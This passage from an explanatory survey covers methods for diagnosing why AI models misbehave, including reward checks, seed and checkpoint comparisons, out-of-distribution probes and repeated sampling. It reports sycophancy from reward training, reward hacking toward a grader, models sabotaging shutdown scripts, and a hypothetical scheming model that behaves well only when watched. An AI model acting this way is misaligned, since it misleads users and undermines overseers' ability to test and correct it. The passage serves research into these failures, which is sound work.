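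Shah and colleagues classify the skin program as goal misgeneralization, with detecting rulers as its goal. But the capability they credit it with is detecting features in images, which is much less than recognising a tumour. The diagnosis depends on which of these abilities the intended goal requires. If training on a few photographs without rulers makes the program accurate, it had probably already learned what tumours look like, and the ruler was a misleading signal. If it needs as many photographs as an untrained program, it never learned to recognise tumours, perhaps because rulers made that unnecessary. It would then have both a wrong goal and a missing skill that resulted from it.

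## Checking training reward and comparing training histories

To find out whether detecting rulers ever earned the skin-cancer program any reward, its developers could score it on new photographs from the same source as the training ones, then paint out the rulers and score it again. If the score fell, the rulers had been helping. Much the same check works for other behaviours, as long as someone still has the training distribution and the original reward.

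### The reward check, step by step

The procedure below combines steps from several studies with some ordinary experimental controls.

1. Draw new situations from the training distribution, in the same proportions as in training. The training examples themselves won't do, because the model may have memorised them.
2. Let the model respond, and score its responses with the original reward.
3. Make a matching set of responses without the suspect behaviour, changing as little else as possible, and score those too.
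4. Make a third set with an equally large but irrelevant edit, in case editing lowers the score by itself.

Suppose a customer-service model apologises when people ask how big a refund they are due, but never states the amount. Its training reward is a score out of ten.

| Result in new training situations | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The score falls from 7 to 6 without the apology | The apology earned reward |
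| The score is 7 with or without it | The apology is a by-product that earned nothing |
| The score is 2 with or without it, and 8 when a person fills in the right amount | The model never learned to work out refunds |

The last diagnosis also requires that the model get the amount wrong when someone asks only for a number, because a model that gets it right has the skill and isn't using it.

A check on the finished model can miss a behaviour that earned reward only early in training, before the model had learned anything better. Developers can repeat the check on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

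Comparing average scores can also mislead if training pushes hard towards high reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much a behaviour grows under an idealised form of reward training. Let *p* be the share of replies that show the behaviour beforehand, *r* the reward, and *β* the strength of the push towards reward. Then

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

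Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) among replies that show the behaviour, *m*₀ is the average among the other replies, and *Z* is the average over all replies. When *β* is small, the sign of the change depends on which group has the higher average reward. When *β* is large, a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

Suppose half of a model's replies agree with a user's false belief. Nine in ten of these earn a reward of 0 and the rest earn 3, an average of 0.3, while every reply that corrects the user earns 0.5. Agreement falls to 49 per cent of replies if *β* is 0.2, but rises to 94 per cent if *β* is 2, although correcting the user still earns more on average.

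### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

OpenAI ran something close to this check on a mostly harmless habit, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of the word. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as those in the rest of ChatGPT.

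The company compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The outputs with these words scored higher on the reward for the Nerdy personality in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This is good evidence that training rewarded the habit, though those outputs may also have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same output would have isolated the word's effect.

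Goblins also became more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward never applied. A check of only ordinary prompts could therefore have missed the cause. Later, OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example replies it used to train GPT-5.5. Training on examples rewards a model for reproducing them, so this training probably rewarded goblins in ordinary responses, where they had begun as a by-product.

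### Scoring what the designers wanted

A reward check can show that training rewarded a behaviour, but not that anyone wanted it. Developers therefore also have to score the same replies against their intentions, as an update to GPT-4o showed.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to several changes that together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. One of these changes was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

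For example, suppose the main reward is 1 point lower for a flattering reply than for a frank one, and the feedback reward is 2 points higher. If feedback has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering reply's total reward minus the frank one's is 3*w* − 1 points. The flattering reply therefore scores higher overall once *w* exceeds one third, even though neither reward has changed.

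Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured the same thing as the new reward and was a poor check on it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet no pre-launch evaluation tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

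If OpenAI's assessment is right, the flattery resulted from a misspecified reward, not a mismatch, because it was rewarded in training even though it was already unwanted then. Scoring flattering and frank replies with each reward separately would test this assessment.

### A habit that no example rewarded

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied this stage in OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data and checkpoints. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model dropped it in 12 per cent of cases before preference training and in 32 per cent afterwards.

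Almost none of the training pairs resembled this situation. A search of about 260,000 pairs found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for an update that the model had missed. The pairs didn't reward agreement with falsehoods either. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was chosen 10.6 per cent of the time.

Even so, preference training caused the habit. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model had written the chosen reply and a small one the rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when they reversed the labels. They also trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers, and the ratio between the two writers' rates of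 giving in predicted the trained model's rate well.

Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most suspicious made little difference, so no small set of pairs was responsible. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure after removing 30,000. Filtering can work for other behaviours. In the older OLMo 2, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour to particular preference pairs, and removing those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent.

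Checking OLMo 3's training reward would have correctly classed giving in to objections as a by-product, but it would not have shown where the behavior came from. Researchers needed to compare models with different training histories to find that out.

### Identical training, different models

By-products can also arise by chance. A model's partly random starting weights and the random order of its training examples both depend on a number called the seed. If models that differ only in their seeds all share a habit, something in their common training or design probably produced it. If some of them do just as well in training without the habit, it wasn't needed to earn the reward.

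McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained model. They scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new sentences similar to those used in training.

The team then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and on pairs like this the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two groups of copies, one that makes some use of grammar and one that mostly ignores word order.

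A reward check on one of the bag-of-words copies might well show that the shortcut earned reward, because that copy has no alternative to it. But training didn't require such heavy reliance on the shortcut, since the other copies relied on it less. When the first sentence was in the passive, however, as in "The lawyer was visited by the doctor", no copy scored above 4 per cent. The training data, or the pretrained model all the copies started from, is a more likely cause of that failure than the seed.

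D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. In a structural failure, the training data favour the wrong solution, so identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

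Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is now the rate of transmission and *D* is how many days people stay infectious. A *β* of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a *β* of 0.7 with a *D* of 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 5 per cent with the second.

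D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in practical systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated ones.

More recent language models also vary with the seed, though usually less than the copies of BERT. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares sets of five models that had the same extra training with different seeds. The extra training made every set more harmful, so chance doesn't explain the increase, but its size depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that some cognitive biases nearly vanished with one seed and were much stronger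 with another.

Scale may reduce the problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models with different seeds drift apart during pretraining, and that larger ones later become more alike again while smaller ones don't. However, the comparison was of next-word predictions, which may agree closely even when rarer behaviours differ.

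Not every surprising behaviour is underspecified, either. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a search for training schedules that would teach one such task equally well with less of the wider misbehaviour, but none clearly succeeded.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each released stage of three open models. By the end of the stage before preference training (usually supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies), the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, although many researchers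 have blamed it for sycophancy.

One of the three models was OLMo 3, in which Blank and colleagues had found a large rise. The two teams' results for the same pair of checkpoints are very different:

| Measure of sycophancy in OLMo 3 | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a short objection (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
| Drops a correct answer after a series of rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
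| Agrees with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Protects the user's self-image, on average across four measures (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with one that cited a source. The model probably gave in to many of them before preference training, so the rate at which it gave in had less room to rise. As with organisms, the answer depends on exactly which trait the researchers measure.

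*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains more of the disagreement by testing 13 checkpoints from five model families. Models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But when a user merely objected to their answer, most of them stuck to it. Every checkpoint from later training stages gave in more often. Deference to a suggestion therefore seems to come from pretraining, while giving in to an objection seems to come from later stages.

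They also separate how firmly a model holds its answer from how much a suggestion shifts it. The model's lead is the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and its answer changes only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Suppose a suggestion lowers a pretrained model's lead by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5, and a later checkpoint's lead by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5. Only the pretrained model changes its answer, although the suggestion shifted the later checkpoint more. A researcher who counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less deferential.

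Checkpoints have also helped researchers study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. A model may learn to do whatever its grader appears to reward. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint from a training run for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint answered 4.

A reward-seeking model looks the same as one that does what its designers want for its own sake, as long as the grader rewards what the designers want, so both pass the reward check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and a second copy on documents with the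 two styles swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed whether they followed the grader or the leadership.

They applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The pull towards the grader's supposed preference tended to grow as training went on, while the pull towards other authorities changed much less. To validate the test, they tried it on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The o3 result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show that reward training always has this effect.

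A single training run also can't show whether a later stage would have had the same effect after a different earlier stage. Models trained differently from the same starting point are more informative, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes such models in a comparison of 741 checkpoints.

### Removing one source of data

Comparing models trained on different data is like comparing human populations with different diets. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much text about misbehaving AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI replaced by other documents, so that both models trained on the same amount of text.

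The researchers then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent.

The filter removed neutral writing about AI as well as stories of AI going wrong, so this comparison can't show which mattered. Adding documents about misaligned AI to the ordinary text tests this more directly, and the effect was small. Misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent on questions that matched the added documents and stayed at 40 per cent on the others. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, cutting the rates to 9 and 6 per cent.

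Tice and colleagues trained each version once, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different seeds. The fall to 9 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance. The effect of the filter is less certain, although it appeared in both sets of questions.

### When the training is secret

Any ChatGPT user could have noticed the goblin references and, by switching personalities, found that the Nerdy one produced most of them, but only OpenAI could discover that a training reward had favoured them.

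| What the company keeps secret | What outsiders can't establish |
|---|---|
| The training reward | Whether a behaviour ever paid |
| The training data | Whether a test situation resembles training, and which data taught the behaviour |
| The checkpoints | At which stage the behaviour appeared |
| The full training recipe | Whether another seed, or different data, would have produced it |

Outsiders can't distinguish a fault of specification from a mismatch without access to the original reward. OpenAI could find out which one explains InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting by checking whether that reward scores a helpful answer above a refusal. Outsiders could train a substitute reward on public ratings, but they couldn't tell whether it agreed with the original on shoplifting.

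Researchers without access to a company's records therefore work mostly with the few models whose developers publish everything. The three models in Yang and colleagues' study have between 3 and 8 billion weights. That is small by current standards, and larger models may acquire their habits differently.

Even these open models have training histories that are only partly public. One of the three started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. Yang and colleagues also point out that commercial models wrote many of the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning. Those models had already been through preference training, using methods that nobody outside the companies can inspect. Some of the sycophancy that seems to come from supervised fine-tuning may therefore have started in the commercial models' preference training.

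## Testing models outside their training distribution

An out-of-distribution probe is a test that differs from the training distribution in one chosen way. To design one, testers have to guess which features always went together in training. Training records make that guess easier but aren't essential, so outsiders who can't see how a company trained its model can still test the finished model. If the model fails the probe, a few extra checks can show whether it has the wrong goal or has lost a skill.

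### Separating a wrong goal from a lost skill

The video-game agent ran past the moved coin to the end of the level. In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" had produced the same behaviour, so a tester could not distinguish them with any number of ordinary levels. The tester has to move the coin and keep the enemies, obstacles and graphics the same. If the graphics changed too, either change could have caused a failure.

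An agent that misses the moved coin may be heading for something else, or it may be unable to cope with the altered level. To find out which, testers can check whether it still dodges enemies and finishes levels, and whether a little extra training is enough for it to collect moved coins. They can also return the coin to the end of the level, much like a biologist's restoration test. If the agent then succeeds again, moving the coin caused the failure.

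Restoring the original conditions doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The agent that got stuck when its view was upside down had lost a skill, and it too recovered once its view was upright. The predictions below are inferred from the definitions of the two failures.

| Test | Wrong goal | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cues that coincided in training | Competently does something else | Gets stuck or acts at random |
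| Give a little training on the intended task | Learns it quickly | Learns it about as slowly as an untrained model |
| Restore the training-time cue | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the change had disabled the skill |

Testers also have to allow for luck, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment, they included a control in which the coin was invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as it had with a visible coin, so it probably collected the moved coins by accident.

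### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the original experiment in a game called CoinRun. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past it, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so they could tell whether agents were missing fewer coins only because more of them died or got stuck.

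These were new agents, so the result shows how to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal, not how quickly the original agent could have unlearned it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

The original agent's goal was still uncertain. The coin had always stood next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

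An agent trained in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner also relied on location, unless the region was quite large. How much variety training needs evidently depends on the game.

A second maze agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. In 102 test trials, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent learned a wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to find lines.

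In the last game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to earn the most reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys they already had. That looks more like a failure to understand the display than a wrong goal.

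Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition, which compares how well a goal and an unoptimised policy explain an agent's path. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths to the goal's old position were about 8 million times as probable under the goal explanation, while random paths were about 20 times as probable under the unoptimised policy. The method separated the two failures correctly, but the researchers had scripted these paths themselves. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large, complex environments.

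### A bad guide and a needless question

One agent followed a bot to coloured spheres in the wrong order. It received a penalty for each mistake and could see its past rewards, but it kept following the bot and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This is evidence against a general breakdown, since a broken agent would usually score around zero, and this agent had to navigate well to score so badly.

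In the intended task, the agent has to navigate and also work out the right order from its rewards when nobody shows it. Running it without a bot would test that second skill. If it couldn't find the order alone, its following a bad guide would be partly due to a missing ability.

Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher performed well with one or three unknowns, but it asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and after the user replied "6", it answered 8.

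Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, and its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. The examples had made asking at least one question look like part of the task. If a tester replaced the 6 with an unknown, asking a question would be useful again.

Experiments like these show that wrong goals can occur, but not how often, because researchers designed many of the experiments to produce the effect. In 2023, Hadshar judged the known examples sparse and open to interpretation.

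### Hundreds of mazes

Later work has been more systematic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. They trained most agents on one object and then on another. They then tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had encountered.

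They then checked whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. In their model, each object has a score *s*, and the probability of choosing object A over object B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If objects A and B had scores of 2 and 1, for example, the agent would choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Brown and Young estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were correct for 89.7 per cent of those pairs. Agents that had simply broken down in unfamiliar mazes would not have been so predictable.

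Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose by colour and preferred the yellow gem, so one pair of objects is a poor basis for a general claim about what agents attend to. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when it no longer rewarded them. A tester who knew only about the last stage might be unable to explain such a preference.

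*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for a training method that prevents wrong goals. It compares maximising average reward with minimising the worst regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is at the end of all but one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, so training on average reward does little to correct it. But on that one level its regret may be the entire reward. The paper proves that, in its setting, approximately maximising average reward can produce a wrong goal, while minimising the worst regret can't. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were better at preventing wrong goals than randomly varying the levels, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

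### Response curves

Changing one feature of the input gradually gives a tester a curve, rather than the two points, before and after, that come from moving a coin. The curve can be read much like a reaction norm, with the model's weights as the genotype, the feature as the environment, and the rate of some behaviour as the phenotype.

Testing at two points may not be enough. A tester who tried Gopher with only one and three unknowns would have missed its needless questions.

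Shah and colleagues measured how the behaviour of the agent that learned to chop down trees varied with the number of trees left. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to hold back when few are left. The agent's "affinity" for trees is about 0 if it chops no more than random movement would and about 1 if it chops as greedily as it can. When the agent first became good at chopping, it still went for trees when only one to three remained. Much later, its affinity was close to zero with up to six trees left and rose sharply at seven. The early agent chopped well, but its behaviour changed too little as trees became scarce.

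A goal can also be partly wrong. Another of their agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. But it shifted somewhat towards apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and "always prefer shields".

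Testers of a language model can plot a second curve for the skill the task requires. In this invented example, they add more and more alarming words to harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

| Alarming words in the request | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 1% | 3% | 20% | 65% | 90% |
| Model correctly judges the request harmless when asked | 98% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

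The best refusal rate is zero throughout, so the model moves further from the optimum as more alarming words are added. Its ability to recognise a harmless request hardly changes, but it isn't using that skill, which suggests that it responds to the words as a cue. If recognition (second row) had fallen as refusals (first row) rose, a lost skill would have been the better explanation.

As with animals, the curve is most informative within the range that training covered. A sentence with eight alarming words might make any model behave strangely. Added words also aren't equal steps the way degrees of temperature are, so testers should vary which words they add and in what order.

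### Asking the same question many times

A response curve averages many replies, but their spread may also be informative. A model that makes the same mistake every time may have a stable wrong aim, while different mistakes each time may mean that something is breaking down.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split a model's error into two parts:

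error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average response is from the right one, and variance is how much its responses differ from one another. One paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

The measure is easiest to understand for coding tasks, where the researchers recorded which automatic checks a program passed. Suppose a model passes a check with probability *p*, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so its error-incoherence is *p*. Over many checks, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a model would pass a check on another attempt after failing it.

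Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on coding and on science, general-knowledge and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, even across attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, except where training itself rewarded a bad goal.

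### Why consistency can mislead

RobertM disputes this reading in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One objection is that the measure is a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can still count as highly incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would still be safer, because any unwanted goals it pursued would vary from one run to the next. But in the comments on that critique, the research team accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing word, and one member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

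RobertM's other objection matters more for diagnosis. A model may make the same mistake every time because it lacks an ability rather than because it aims at something else. In one of Hägele and colleagues' experiments, small models that learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function consistently missed that point because they couldn't follow the procedure for long enough. Sohl-Dickstein said he didn't understand RobertM's distinction, but it is the one between a capability failure and a wrong goal.

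Many consistent errors don't seem to involve a wrong goal. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident factual errors by post-trained models and found that in 68.4 per cent of cases, the model gave the same invented name in repeated samples. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat a clinical mistake when the same situation was reworded. People also repeat their reasoning errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the correlation between participants' accuracy on a first and a second presentation was 0.60.

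An apparent model error may also be a scoring error. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking things up. Consistent errors made up 61 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Claude was right more often. But among the hard questions that models seemed to get consistently wrong, about 30 per cent of the answers were correct. For example, the automatic marker rejected "Pasek and Paul" because its answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

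Inconsistent answers are just as ambiguous. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the link between reasoning length and inconsistency may come from the questions rather than the models.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify two other harmless causes. The question may have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the answers. To avoid both, they wrote 175 short questions that either had clear answers or involved high stakes, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. From the share of replies in each group, *p*ₖ, they calculated

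*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here e^*H* is the effective number of positions, which is 2 if the replies divide equally between two positions. Leading models averaged 1.06. Researchers had trained one version of GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misbehave much more widely, and this version averaged about 2.4.

Researchers often use such models to study what a misaligned AI would be like, and usually report only how often the models misbehave. Graham and colleagues show why that rate isn't enough. One model, trained on facts from Hitler's biography, supposedly takes on his identity. But it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was, which looks more like a confused association than a stable character. The two least coherent models also scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower on a mathematics test after training, so lost skills may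 explain some of their contradictions, though other incoherent models' scores did not fall.

Graham and colleagues also dispute the results on size. When they reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' data, most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

Repeated sampling is therefore more useful with a separate test of ability. This table combines the explanations above.

| | The model can do the task when a tester isolates it | The model can't |
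|---|---|---|
| Same error each time | Wrong goal or misleading cue | Missing skill or false belief |
| Different errors | Unclear instructions, indifference or lost context | Guessing or breakdown |

### Rewriting one clause

If unclear instructions are a possible cause, testers can clarify them and change nothing else. Graham and colleagues describe how this test was used in a disagreement about shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on working, which looked like self-preservation. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda clarified in the instructions that complying with shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance largely disappeared.

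This is strong evidence against a powerful, stable drive to survive in those models, but weaker evidence that they were merely confused. A model with a real but modest tendency to finish its work regardless of the consequences might also obey a firm enough order. Testers could try several clauses, from a mild clarification to a strict command, and plot resistance against the strength of the clause. If confusion was the cause, a mild clause should work about as well as a strict one. Testers could also schedule the shutdown after the last problem. A drive to survive should still produce resistance then, but a drive to finish the work should not.

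A small change to a test can also show that a model may be indifferent between the options. In one study, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices looked like preferences between nations. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The earlier choices may have reflected little more than the requirement to pick a country.

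*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a restoration test for models that go wrong late in a long task. Testers would repeat the relevant instruction just before the harmful decision. If the model then behaves well, its earlier failure came from losing track of the instruction. If it still fails, they would give it an explicit way to ask for more information. Only failures that persisted after both changes would count as evidence of bad values. The post gives no results. The first step also needs a control, because repeating an instruction emphasises it. Repeating an irrelevant instruction in the same place would show whether the interruption alone changes the model's behaviour.

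### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an unwanted goal and knows that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. Throughout training, it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal. It would behave differently only when it believed it could misbehave without being shut down.

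A scheming model's behaviour depends on whether anyone is checking it. An ordinary test changes something else, such as the position of a coin or the wording of a clause, but someone is still checking, as in training. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the model would behave well every time. Sohl-Dickstein says that a scheming model would count as biased because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of its behaviour overall, but test results can't show a bias that appears only outside tests. In their summary of the research, Hägele and colleagues accept that their method reveals little about hidden objectives.

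Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves and distort the results, even if the model isn't deceptive. The model may have learned to be more cautious in contrived situations. It may also treat a strange scenario as a puzzle or a story and do things it wouldn't do for a real user, making it look more dangerous than it is.

Testers can also vary how easily the model can recognize that it is being tested. For example, they could run the same probe in prompts that look like tests and in prompts that look like ordinary work, and record how often the model does something harmful in each case.

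| | Training-time cue present | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test | 2% | 3% |
| Looks like ordinary work | 2% | 30% |

The bottom row shows that removing the cue causes harm that running only the top row would miss, provided that the two kinds of prompt differ only in how much they resemble tests. Testers can partly check this condition by asking separate copies of the model to guess which prompts are tests. If the copies can tell them apart, recognition may explain the difference between the rows. If they can't, some other difference between the prompts is a more likely explanation, though a model that was hiding what it knew might also pretend not to recognise a test.

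## Comparing in-context learning with the optimum for the training data

A trained language model can learn a task from examples in its input, an ability called in-context learning. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", it will usually answer "dog", although the input contains no instruction to translate. The model's weights don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once they are removed from the input.

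Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, compare in-context learning to phenotypic plasticity, using the water flea's helmet as their biological example. The fixed weights correspond to a genotype, the prompt to an environmental cue and the output to a phenotype. Training, which changes the weights slowly, corresponds to evolution. They limit the comparison to function and don't claim that the mechanisms are alike.

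Biologists seldom know what the best plastic response would have been, but researchers can calculate it for models trained on small artificial tasks. They can work out the best answer to a prompt under two assumptions, that only the training tasks occur or that any task of the same kind may occur. They can then compare the trained model's answers with both.

### Two best answers to one prompt

Linear regression is the standard case. Each prompt contains pairs of an input *x* and an output *y*, related by

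*y* = *w*·*x* + noise

Here *x* is a list of *D* numbers, *w* is a hidden list of *D* coefficients, and the noise has variance *σ*². Each *w* defines one task. All the examples in a prompt come from the same task, and the model has to predict *y* for a new *x*.

Suppose that training used only *M* tasks, *w*₁ to *w*_M, equally often. The best predictor for the training data gives each of those tasks a weight *q*ᵢ according to how well it fits the examples, and takes the average:

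*ŵ* = Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ = exp[−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ)² / 2*σ*²]

The sum over *j* covers the examples in the prompt. This is the memorising predictor, and no other predictor has a lower average squared error on the training tasks.

If any task is possible, and each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best predictor is ridge regression:

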